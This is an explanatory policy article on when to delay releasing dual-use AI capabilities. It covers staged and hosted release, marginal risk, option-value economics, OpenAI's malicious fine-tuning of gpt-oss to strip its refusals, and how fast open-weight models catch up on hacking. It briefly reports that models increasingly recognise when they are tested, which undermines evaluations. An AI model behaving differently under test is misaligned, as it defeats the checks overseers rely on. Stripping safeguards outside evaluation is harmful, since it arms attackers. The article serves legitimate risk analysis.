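# Release timing for dual-use AI capabilities: when delay lowers long-run risk and when it raises it

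## What is being delayed when an AI capability is held back?

Release timing is the choice of when, and to whom, a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) makes a new ability available. For example, a company might train a model that can find serious flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and telephone networks run on. It could sell access to everyone at once or post the model online for anyone to download. It could give early access to the firms that maintain the software, so that they can repair the flaws before criminals look for them. It could also keep the model to itself. The US company Anthropic faced roughly this choice in the spring of 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains why Anthropic gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work instead of releasing it to the public.

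A dual-use capability can serve protection or other benefits but also serious harm. Deciding whether to hold one back is hard because defenders and attackers want much the same thing from the model. Mythos Preview, for example, could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Maintainers can use a list of such flaws to write patches, but attackers can use the same list to break in. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was less concerned about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to build exploits, the working pieces of an attack, and join them into a complete one. Maintainers can often repair a flaw from a good description of it, so "finds software flaws" may cover several skills, some more useful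 to attackers than others.

In biology, a skill that helps people design gene therapies could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Some gene therapies enter the body inside the shell of a simple virus, the adeno-associated virus, and their designers need to predict how a genetic change will affect the shell's assembly. Anthropic tested several models on this task, using unpublished candidates from the firm Dyno Therapeutics. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and its sibling models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Shell assembly is the easiest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls far short of showing that a model can design a pathogen. Anthropic still blocked most biology questions in the version it sold to the public, based on this result and other evidence.

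### The ladder of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described release as a scale from fully closed to fully open, and most later work has kept the idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, training data and code are available to anyone. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.) These scales start from a finished model, but developers in 2026 have also delayed earlier steps, so the scale below starts before the model is finished.

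| What the developer can delay | Control it keeps once it has gone ahead |
|---|---|
| Training | It alone holds the weights and can still refuse every use, though thieves now have something to steal. |
| Internal use | It can watch, limit or stop what its own staff and systems do with the model. |
| Announcement that the capability exists | It keeps the model but cannot take back the news that such a model is possible. |
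| Publication of the method | It keeps its own weights but has no say over who rebuilds the capability from the description. |
| Hosted access for selected users | It picks the users, sets their terms, monitors them and can cut them off. |
| Hosted access for all | It can still monitor, filter and switch off, but it knows little about most of its users. |
| Open weights | It has no reliable control over any copy that someone has downloaded. |

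A delay in training also delays every later stage, for defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most advanced models in September 2026 to work on safety, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

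Developers can delay internal use of a model separately from its public release, though internal use gets less attention. Before staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely, in February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It has since adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* pointed out that this is well short of the 60 to 90 days that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models. Pausing public release without an equal pause in internal use widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the models a developer uses internally and those the public can use.

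An unreleased model can still be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Announcing a capability and publishing the methods behind it are both hard to place on a ladder of release stages. Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview's abilities without putting the model on general sale, which it had not done before. Rivals, attackers and defenders all learned from it that the capability was within reach. One technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed opening a system in steps, starting with research papers and the general architecture, then a hosted version, then the weights. That order makes sense if papers are the least useful thing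 to give away, but for a dual-use capability they may not be. A developer can switch off a hosted service but cannot recall a paper, and a well-funded group that reads it may be able to train its own model without safeguards.

Hosted access means use of a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can control how it is used. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane called the deliberate use of this control "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises his idea as a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce its rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. Anthropic showed how fine this control can be in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with separate AI systems that detect requests about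 hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) dates both launches to 9 June. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. After the launch it also suspended access to both models and later restored it, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

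A developer's control over a hosted model is incomplete. Users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the safeguards fail, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them all out. Competitors can also query the model at scale and train their own on the answers, which is called distillation. And a user who is cut off keeps any exploit they have already built.

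Anyone can download, copy and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models have "no undo button". Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, and a licence can forbid certain uses, but neither stops a determined user. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models against the terms of the licence. Once someone has the weights, they can remove the safeguards with little money or effort. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

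### Withholding, staging and the defender-first window

A developer that stops partway up the ladder may be doing one of three quite different things, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

Withholding a model permanently means that the developer never intends to let outsiders use it. That decision covers only one company's model, and the capability stays scarce only until someone else reaches it. Even a permanent refusal by one developer may therefore just delay when the world gets the capability.

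Staged release means widening access in steps, by model size, user group or function, with time between the steps. In the original case, OpenAI staged its text generator GPT-2 by size, releasing four successively larger versions over nine months of 2019. Developers of hosted models now more often stage by user group. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends first offering a hosted model to a few chosen users, because the developer can then update or withdraw every instance with little disruption. It recommends releasing weights, if at all, only after that trial. Fable 5 was staged by function, since the public got the model before they got its hacking skills.

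Developers have to use the pauses between release steps, which Solaiman describes as time to monitor misuse and research possible harms. Solaiman notes that serious research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A staged release can also fail partway through. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

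In a defender-first window, selected defenders have a model and the public does not. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme through which partners received Mythos Preview, offers defenders a "head start", which implies that others will have similar capabilities later. The pause in a staged release gives the developer time to learn about the model, whereas a defender-first window gives other people time to make repairs, so its proper length depends on how fast they can work. The two can overlap, and outsiders cannot distinguish a window with no announced end from withholding. Anthropic announced no plan to sell Mythos Preview itself, but it had said it hoped to offer models of that class to everyone eventually. It did so nine weeks later, with most of the dangerous functions blocked.

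### Marginal risk

It would be a mistake to charge a release with all the harm that people do with the released model, because some of them would have done the same harm with something else. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing substitutes already allow, a substitute being another model or method that gives an actor roughly the capability in question. In symbols:

marginal risk = E[harm if the developer releases] − E[harm if it does not]

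Here E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and both terms cover the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers cause 100 units of harm a year using existing tools. After a release, they cause 60 units a year using the new model, but they would have caused 50 of those anyway with existing tools, so the marginal risk is 10 units a year.

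OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 illustrates the comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological weapons work would need. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so anyone who wanted an unmonitored model of that quality could already download one. Even so, OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

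What a delay holds back depends on which existing models count as substitutes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would scale precautions to how an open release compares with the closed frontier. An open model that exceeds the frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches it would get standard evaluation, and one well below it would get lighter checks. This is workable, but it seems too lenient on open models at or just below the frontier. A hosted model that refuses to help a would-be poisoner, and perhaps reports him, is no substitute for an open model that would help him, however capable the hosted model is. The open model should therefore be compared with the best model he can already use without being stopped.

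The same framework also acknowledges that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, and that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm will follow later. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the release-day measurement less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises accumulation as a problem for the whole approach, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the prevailing level of harm, that level rises by 63%, yet each of the ten developers can truthfully call its own contribution small. Marginal risk is still the right quantity for a single developer's decision, but it is a poor guide to whether the whole sequence of releases is safe.

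### Long-run risk and what determines it

Long-run risk here means total expected harm over years, including the first weeks after a release, minus the harm that a model prevents.

The definition matters because a delay nearly always looks good in the short run. Suppose that a release would cause 12 units of harm while defenders rush to patch flaws, and little after that. If the developer waits three months and nobody repairs anything, the same harm occurs three months later and long-run risk is unchanged. If defenders spend the three months fixing two thirds of the flaws that the model can find, the harm might fall to about 4 units. If another company releases an equivalent model in the second month, with weaker safeguards and no warning, the total could exceed 12. The same delay can therefore lower long-run risk, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on four considerations.

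The first consideration is how irreversible the release is, meaning how hard it would be to undo. Releasing open weights is almost completely irreversible, and offering hosted access is much less so. The case for waiting is therefore stronger before an open-weights release, because waiting preserves option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The diffusion lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others being able to use it, limits what any one developer's restraint can achieve. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people with no commitment to safety (quoted in Willison, 2026).

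The offence-defence balance compares the additional harm attackers can do with a capability to the harm defenders can prevent with it. The balance differs by field. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, whereas in software a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it permanently. The balance can also shift over time if defenders need months to install fixes and attackers need only days to exploit the flaws they find.

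Fourth, a delay by one developer may persuade rivals to slow down, or it may give them the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread through competition for staff and customers, and that pausing all development would be undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, said that their own pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that such decisions are difficult when a company doesn't know whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards.

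## How much is waiting worth when a release cannot be undone?

The idea of option value comes partly from the economics of land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner who can develop a piece of wilderness now or decide later. Development brings immediate benefits but cannot be undone, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in future. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more about that value has a stronger reason to wait than one who expects to learn nothing. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and neither result depends on the planner disliking risk.

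Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value that waiting has when it allows time to learn. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without an opportunity to learn, a delay has drawbacks but no option value.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is also a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a permanent loss of 150, counted once. The numbers are invented, and they measure gains and losses to the world, not the developer's profit. The developer can release now, or wait one period, learn the truth and release only if the model is safe:

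release now: 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

wait and learn: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is the better choice, even though releasing now has a positive expected value and would therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The developer that waits gives up the first period's benefits but avoids the loss.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the value of learning with the net advantage of waiting. In the example, waiting would be worth 0 to a developer that expected to learn nothing, because a release in period two would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the developer would not go ahead. Learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, so the quasi-option value is 9. Releasing now is worth 5, so the net advantage of waiting is only 4. This net advantage can be negative, although quasi-option value never is. If the chance of danger were 5% instead of 10%, for example, releasing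 now would be worth 12.5 and waiting 9.5. Above about 13%, releasing now has a negative expected value, so the developer would reject it even without considering option value. With these pay-offs, option value changes the decision only when the chance of danger is between about 7% and 13%.

Waiting may also fail to settle the question. If it settles it with probability q, and the developer otherwise withholds the model, waiting is worth 9q. That is better than releasing now only if q is above about 0.56.

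That calculation assumes that good and bad news are equally reliable, but safety test results may not be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Mila institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Suppose that tests catch a dangerous model with probability s and never raise a false alarm, and that the model is released whenever they find nothing. A missed danger costs 140 (150 less one period's benefit of 10), so waiting is worth 9 − 14(1 − s). The tests must catch about 71% of dangerous models for waiting to be better than releasing now.

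Now suppose that learning is certain, but a rival releases an equivalent model in period two with probability r, whatever the first developer has found. If the model is safe, this changes nothing. If it is dangerous, the world gets the benefit of 10 and the loss of 150 despite the first developer's restraint:

wait, with a possible rival: 9 + r × 0.1 × (10 − 150) = 9 − 14r

When a rival might also release, waiting is better than releasing now only if the probability r that it does is below about 0.29. If the rival is certain to release, waiting is worth −5, which is 10 less than releasing now, because the harm happens anyway and the delay forfeits the first period's benefits. The probability r depends on the diffusion lag and on whether the rival believes the first developer's warning.

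These two weaknesses compound. If q is the chance of learning the truth and r is the chance of a rival release, waiting is worth 9q(1 − r) − 5r. Waiting is still clearly better than releasing now if q is 80% and a rival release is impossible, or if r is 20% and the developer is certain to learn the truth. But if q is 80% and r is 20%, waiting is worth about 4.8, slightly less than releasing now. A developer that checks each condition separately could therefore wait when it should not.

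### When the prospect of learning favours caution

The example has only two choices, release or no release. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that in such all-or-nothing cases, the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible choice more attractive relative to the flexible one. More information can only help a developer that has waited, because it can act on useful news and ignore the rest, whereas a developer that has already released cannot use what it learns later.

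But many release decisions are matters of degree, such as how many users to admit. For these, Epstein gives a more general condition. Let x be the size of the first commitment, and let J(x, π) be the best expected result still attainable by someone whose later beliefs are π. The slope of J with respect to x measures how a slightly larger first commitment changes later prospects. Better information spreads beliefs out, because someone who learns the truth ends up at 0% or 100% instead of staying at 10%. If the slope is concave in π, its average over spread-out beliefs is no higher than its value at the average belief, and the prospect of better information favors a smaller first commitment. If the slope is convex in π, that prospect favors a larger one. If the slope is neither, the direction depends on the case.

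The worked example meets the condition. If the developer will learn nothing, its belief stays at 10%, and a full early release leads to a loss of 5 in period two. If it will learn the truth, there is a 90% chance that the early release causes no loss, because the developer would have released anyway, and a 10% chance that it causes a loss of 140, for an average loss of 14. The first-period benefit of 10 exceeds the loss of 5 but not the loss of 14, so a full early release is worthwhile only if the developer will learn nothing.

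Epstein also found cases in which the effect can reverse. In one, a person decides how much wealth to spend now, which is irreversible, and how much to save. Expecting to know more about investment returns soon gives the person a reason to save more, because they will be able to invest the money better. But better information also makes any given sum of savings more useful, so the person can afford to spend more today. The person's aversion to risk determines which reason is stronger. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar conflict for substances whose damage builds up with total use. In their model, the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier restraint only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, exceeds twice their aversion to risk.

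Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary, so a case that fails them may still favour caution. They regard the true exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. For a decision to publish weights, which is close to all-or-nothing, Epstein's simpler result is enough to show whether learning favours release or delay. The effect of learning is less clear when a developer gradually widens hosted access, because misuse may build up with use and the developer can restrict access again.

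### Learning in the laboratory and learning through use

All these results assume that the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field holds enough oil to be worth exploiting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, though perhaps only a small amount. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental policy, because biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down.

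Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree about the same assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. There is some probability that the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses, and then some sectors will be unable to switch back. They assume that a single planner decides for everyone and cares only about average outcomes, that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, and that society learns about the danger simply as time passes without a disaster. When the damage exceeds the technology's output, the planner should adopt it in a sector only if

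αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλ is the current expected rate of disaster (the belief μ that one is coming, multiplied by its arrival rate λ), and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the net damage. In it, δ is the damage rate, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

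Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology eventually calls for slower adoption, because its future damage grows faster too and a short delay matters less when the future at stake is very large. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. These figures are a poor guide to how long an AI developer should wait. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner still puts the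 chance of one at about 8%, so the slow learning is largely built into the inputs. The model also leaves out rivals who might adopt the technology anyway. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead models information that comes from adoption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so without adoption there is no learning. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful AI also does damage of 4 per period, and that both periods count equally. A planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If adoption is reversible and reveals whether AI is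 harmful, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, because the planner can abandon a harmful AI after the first period.

If adoption is irreversible, learning through use leads optimists to adopt less and pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% should adopt in about two thirds of the economy at first, rather than everywhere, as he would without learning. A planner who puts it at 28% would refuse to adopt without learning, but with it should adopt in about 43% of the economy. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and confirms that, when adoption is irreversible, it favours delay, or at least never favours earlier adoption.

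Before releasing a dual-use model, a developer can test privately whether it finds flaws in real software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but cannot easily measure how criminals will organise around it or how quickly hospitals will install patches. Gans similarly argues that laboratory findings carry over when the process under study stays stable, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the AI. A developer can still learn from use without releasing the model to everyone. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a way to gain knowledge while keeping the later decision open, whereas pure waiting builds no capability inside the firm.

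### What a delay cannot give back

Delay also causes irreversible harm. Patients may die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped researchers develop sooner, and criminals may break into a hospital through a flaw that the model would have found. The worked example includes such losses in the 10 that the world forgoes in period one, but a delay may also reduce the benefits attainable later. If this further permanent damage is C, waiting is worth 9 − C, and is worse than releasing immediately once C exceeds 4, or 40% of one period's benefits.

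C could become large if a cautious developer loses its lead, because it may never recover its influence over how others build and release AI. Restrictions can also discourage later work. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Because this drop followed a legal risk rather than a voluntary pause, it shows only that caution can have lasting effects on innovation.

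Environmental economists faced the same objection. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's point that a society which invests in pollution control, and then learns that the pollution did little damage, cannot quickly get its money back. Irreversibility therefore favours the choice that keeps more options open, which is not always delay. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a version of the precautionary principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A single AI developer usually cannot freeze the status quo, because withholding its own model does not stop others from releasing theirs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of open-weight releases, accordingly includes a yearly cost for delay and allows others to acquire substitutes in the meantime.

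A short delay usually forfeits only the benefits the model would have provided during that time, while an irreversible release can cause harm for as long as people use the model. The main exception is a lost lead, which can outlast the delay and is the hardest loss to estimate.

### Which releases can a developer take back?

In practice, a release is reversible to the extent that the developer can still prevent future harm after discovering a danger. The table starts with the most reversible step.

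| Release | Harm that remains after the developer reacts |
|---|---|
| Internal use | Damage the model has already done, and any copy that thieves have taken |
| Hosted access for selected users | Exploits, designs and knowledge that those users already have |
| Hosted access for all | The same, among many more people whom the developer may be unable to trace, plus any models that rivals have trained on the answers |
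| Published method | Every later model that others build from it, though they need time, skill and computing power |
| Open weights | Every use of every downloaded copy, starting at once |

Placing published methods above open weights is a judgement. Rebuilding a model from a description takes time, which defenders can use. The order could reverse for a method that is easy to copy. Open weights also carry a risk from well-meaning users. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which such users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

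Being able to reverse a release can make it better than waiting. In the worked example, suppose the developer offers hosted access in period one, discovers any danger through use, and shuts the model down after a loss of L. This is worth 10 + 9 − 0.1L. If L is 30, the total is 16, compared with 9 for waiting and 5 for an irreversible release. Hosted access remains better than waiting until L reaches 100, two thirds of the full loss. This result depends on the developer noticing the danger in time and on the harm stopping when the service does. A single engineered pathogen could violate both conditions, and then hosted access would offer little more protection than open weights.

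### Testing before an irreversible release: gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. Earlier tests of open models mostly measured whether they refused harmful requests. The researchers instead removed the safeguards, as an attacker would, and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

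They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into systems built with security flaws.

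OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

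In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

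The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Every model tested, including o3, scored 0% without hints in five simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably be detected. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

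OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company released it. In the worked example's terms, the tests lowered the estimated chance of danger before an irreversible step, without exposing the public to the model. The tests were a much more serious attempt at lab learning than counting refusals.

It is harder to say how many dangers such a test would miss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and included no real zero-day vulnerabilities, and that better tools around the model might have improved its performance. They did not give competing open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. That error makes the test more cautious on the second question but not on the first. The tests also used 2025 tools, while the weights will remain available to people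 with better ones. A test of one model also cannot rule out risk building up gradually across releases, which Wallace and colleagues warn about.

Stronger models make the first question harder to answer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that with existing methods it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached its next capability threshold. For a developer in that position, waiting longer may be worth little without better tests.

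## How soon do others reach a capability that one developer withholds?

A developer that holds a model back gains little if someone else releases an equivalent one in the meantime. How soon that happens depends on what counts as equivalent. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ranked both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, and criminals who want a capable model that nobody monitors usually have to wait for open weights. Researchers therefore tend to measure the diffusion lag as how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose weights stay private. For hacking skills in 2026, most estimates fall between four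 and eight months.

### Six routes, and what withholding does to each

| Route | How others get the capability | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Another developer trains its own model to the same level. | Little, unless the rival would have learned from the public version |
| Distillation | A rival trains its model on the answers of a better one. | Strong, because the rival has no answers to collect |
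| Theft | Someone copies the weights. | Little, because the weights still exist |
| Published methods | Rivals rebuild the capability from papers and code. | None, if the developer publishes the methods anyway |
| Falling compute cost | Better chips and algorithms make the same training cheaper. | Almost none |
| Knowing that it is possible | Rivals invest more because someone has shown that the goal is within reach. | None, once the developer announces the result |

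Distillation is the only route to a capability that withholding reliably slows, and people disagree about how much distillation matters. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling US models. Moonshot has not responded. Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how many months distillation saves. Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at building exploits.

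Withholding a model's weights does more to prevent leaks than to prevent theft. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began giving its weights to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). A developer that gives its partners only hosted access avoids that kind of leak, but a thief could still try to steal the weights from the developer's own servers.

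The August 2026 model GLM-5.3 shows how fast a rival can move by its own efforts. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, kept the base model it had used for GLM-5.2 in June and scaled up post-training, the later phase in which a model practises tasks. This raised the model's ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, but said that its hacking skills improved faster than expected. It is hard to know whether the news about Mythos Preview encouraged this work, but much of what GLM-5.3 needed was already in a model that anyone could download and that no US company could have withheld.

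### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread even when nobody leaks or copies anything. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware converts the money into computation, and algorithms convert the computation into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

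Here f_h is the amount of computation the money buys, and f_a is the performance the computation yields. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance each year. The developers with the biggest budgets also benefit, so they keep reaching new capabilities first while older capabilities spread to other developers. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to follow the same pattern.

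The pattern holds only if everyone has access to the improvements and performance still has room to grow. But leading developers keep some of their best algorithms secret and have raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. When a task has a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does, the leaders can barely improve and everyone else catches up.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. As a rough guide, these trends together would halve the cost of a fixed result about every six and a half months. This rate closely matches another of their figures, a fall in the cost of training one image classifier from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

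At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would still cost about $50 million six and a half months from now, and it would take more than three and a half years to reach $1 million. Costs for language models may well fall at a different rate, but cheaper computing probably cannot by itself explain a lag of a few months. A developer that catches up that quickly must already have a large budget or a shortcut, such as distillation or someone else's published method.

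Once a developer publishes a model's weights, small groups only have to pay to run the model, so they don't have to wait for training to become cheap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the most capable models from a year or less earlier, a finding listed in its *Open-weight models*.

### AISI's study of the open-closed lag

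AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, its candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking, with earlier closed models. One of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Of these tasks, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and 8 needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

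The other tests were cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack on one range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI generally averaged ten runs per model, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model it matched on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
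| Result on The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one full-length range run (about $85 for either Opus model) | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per task that both it and its closed match always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

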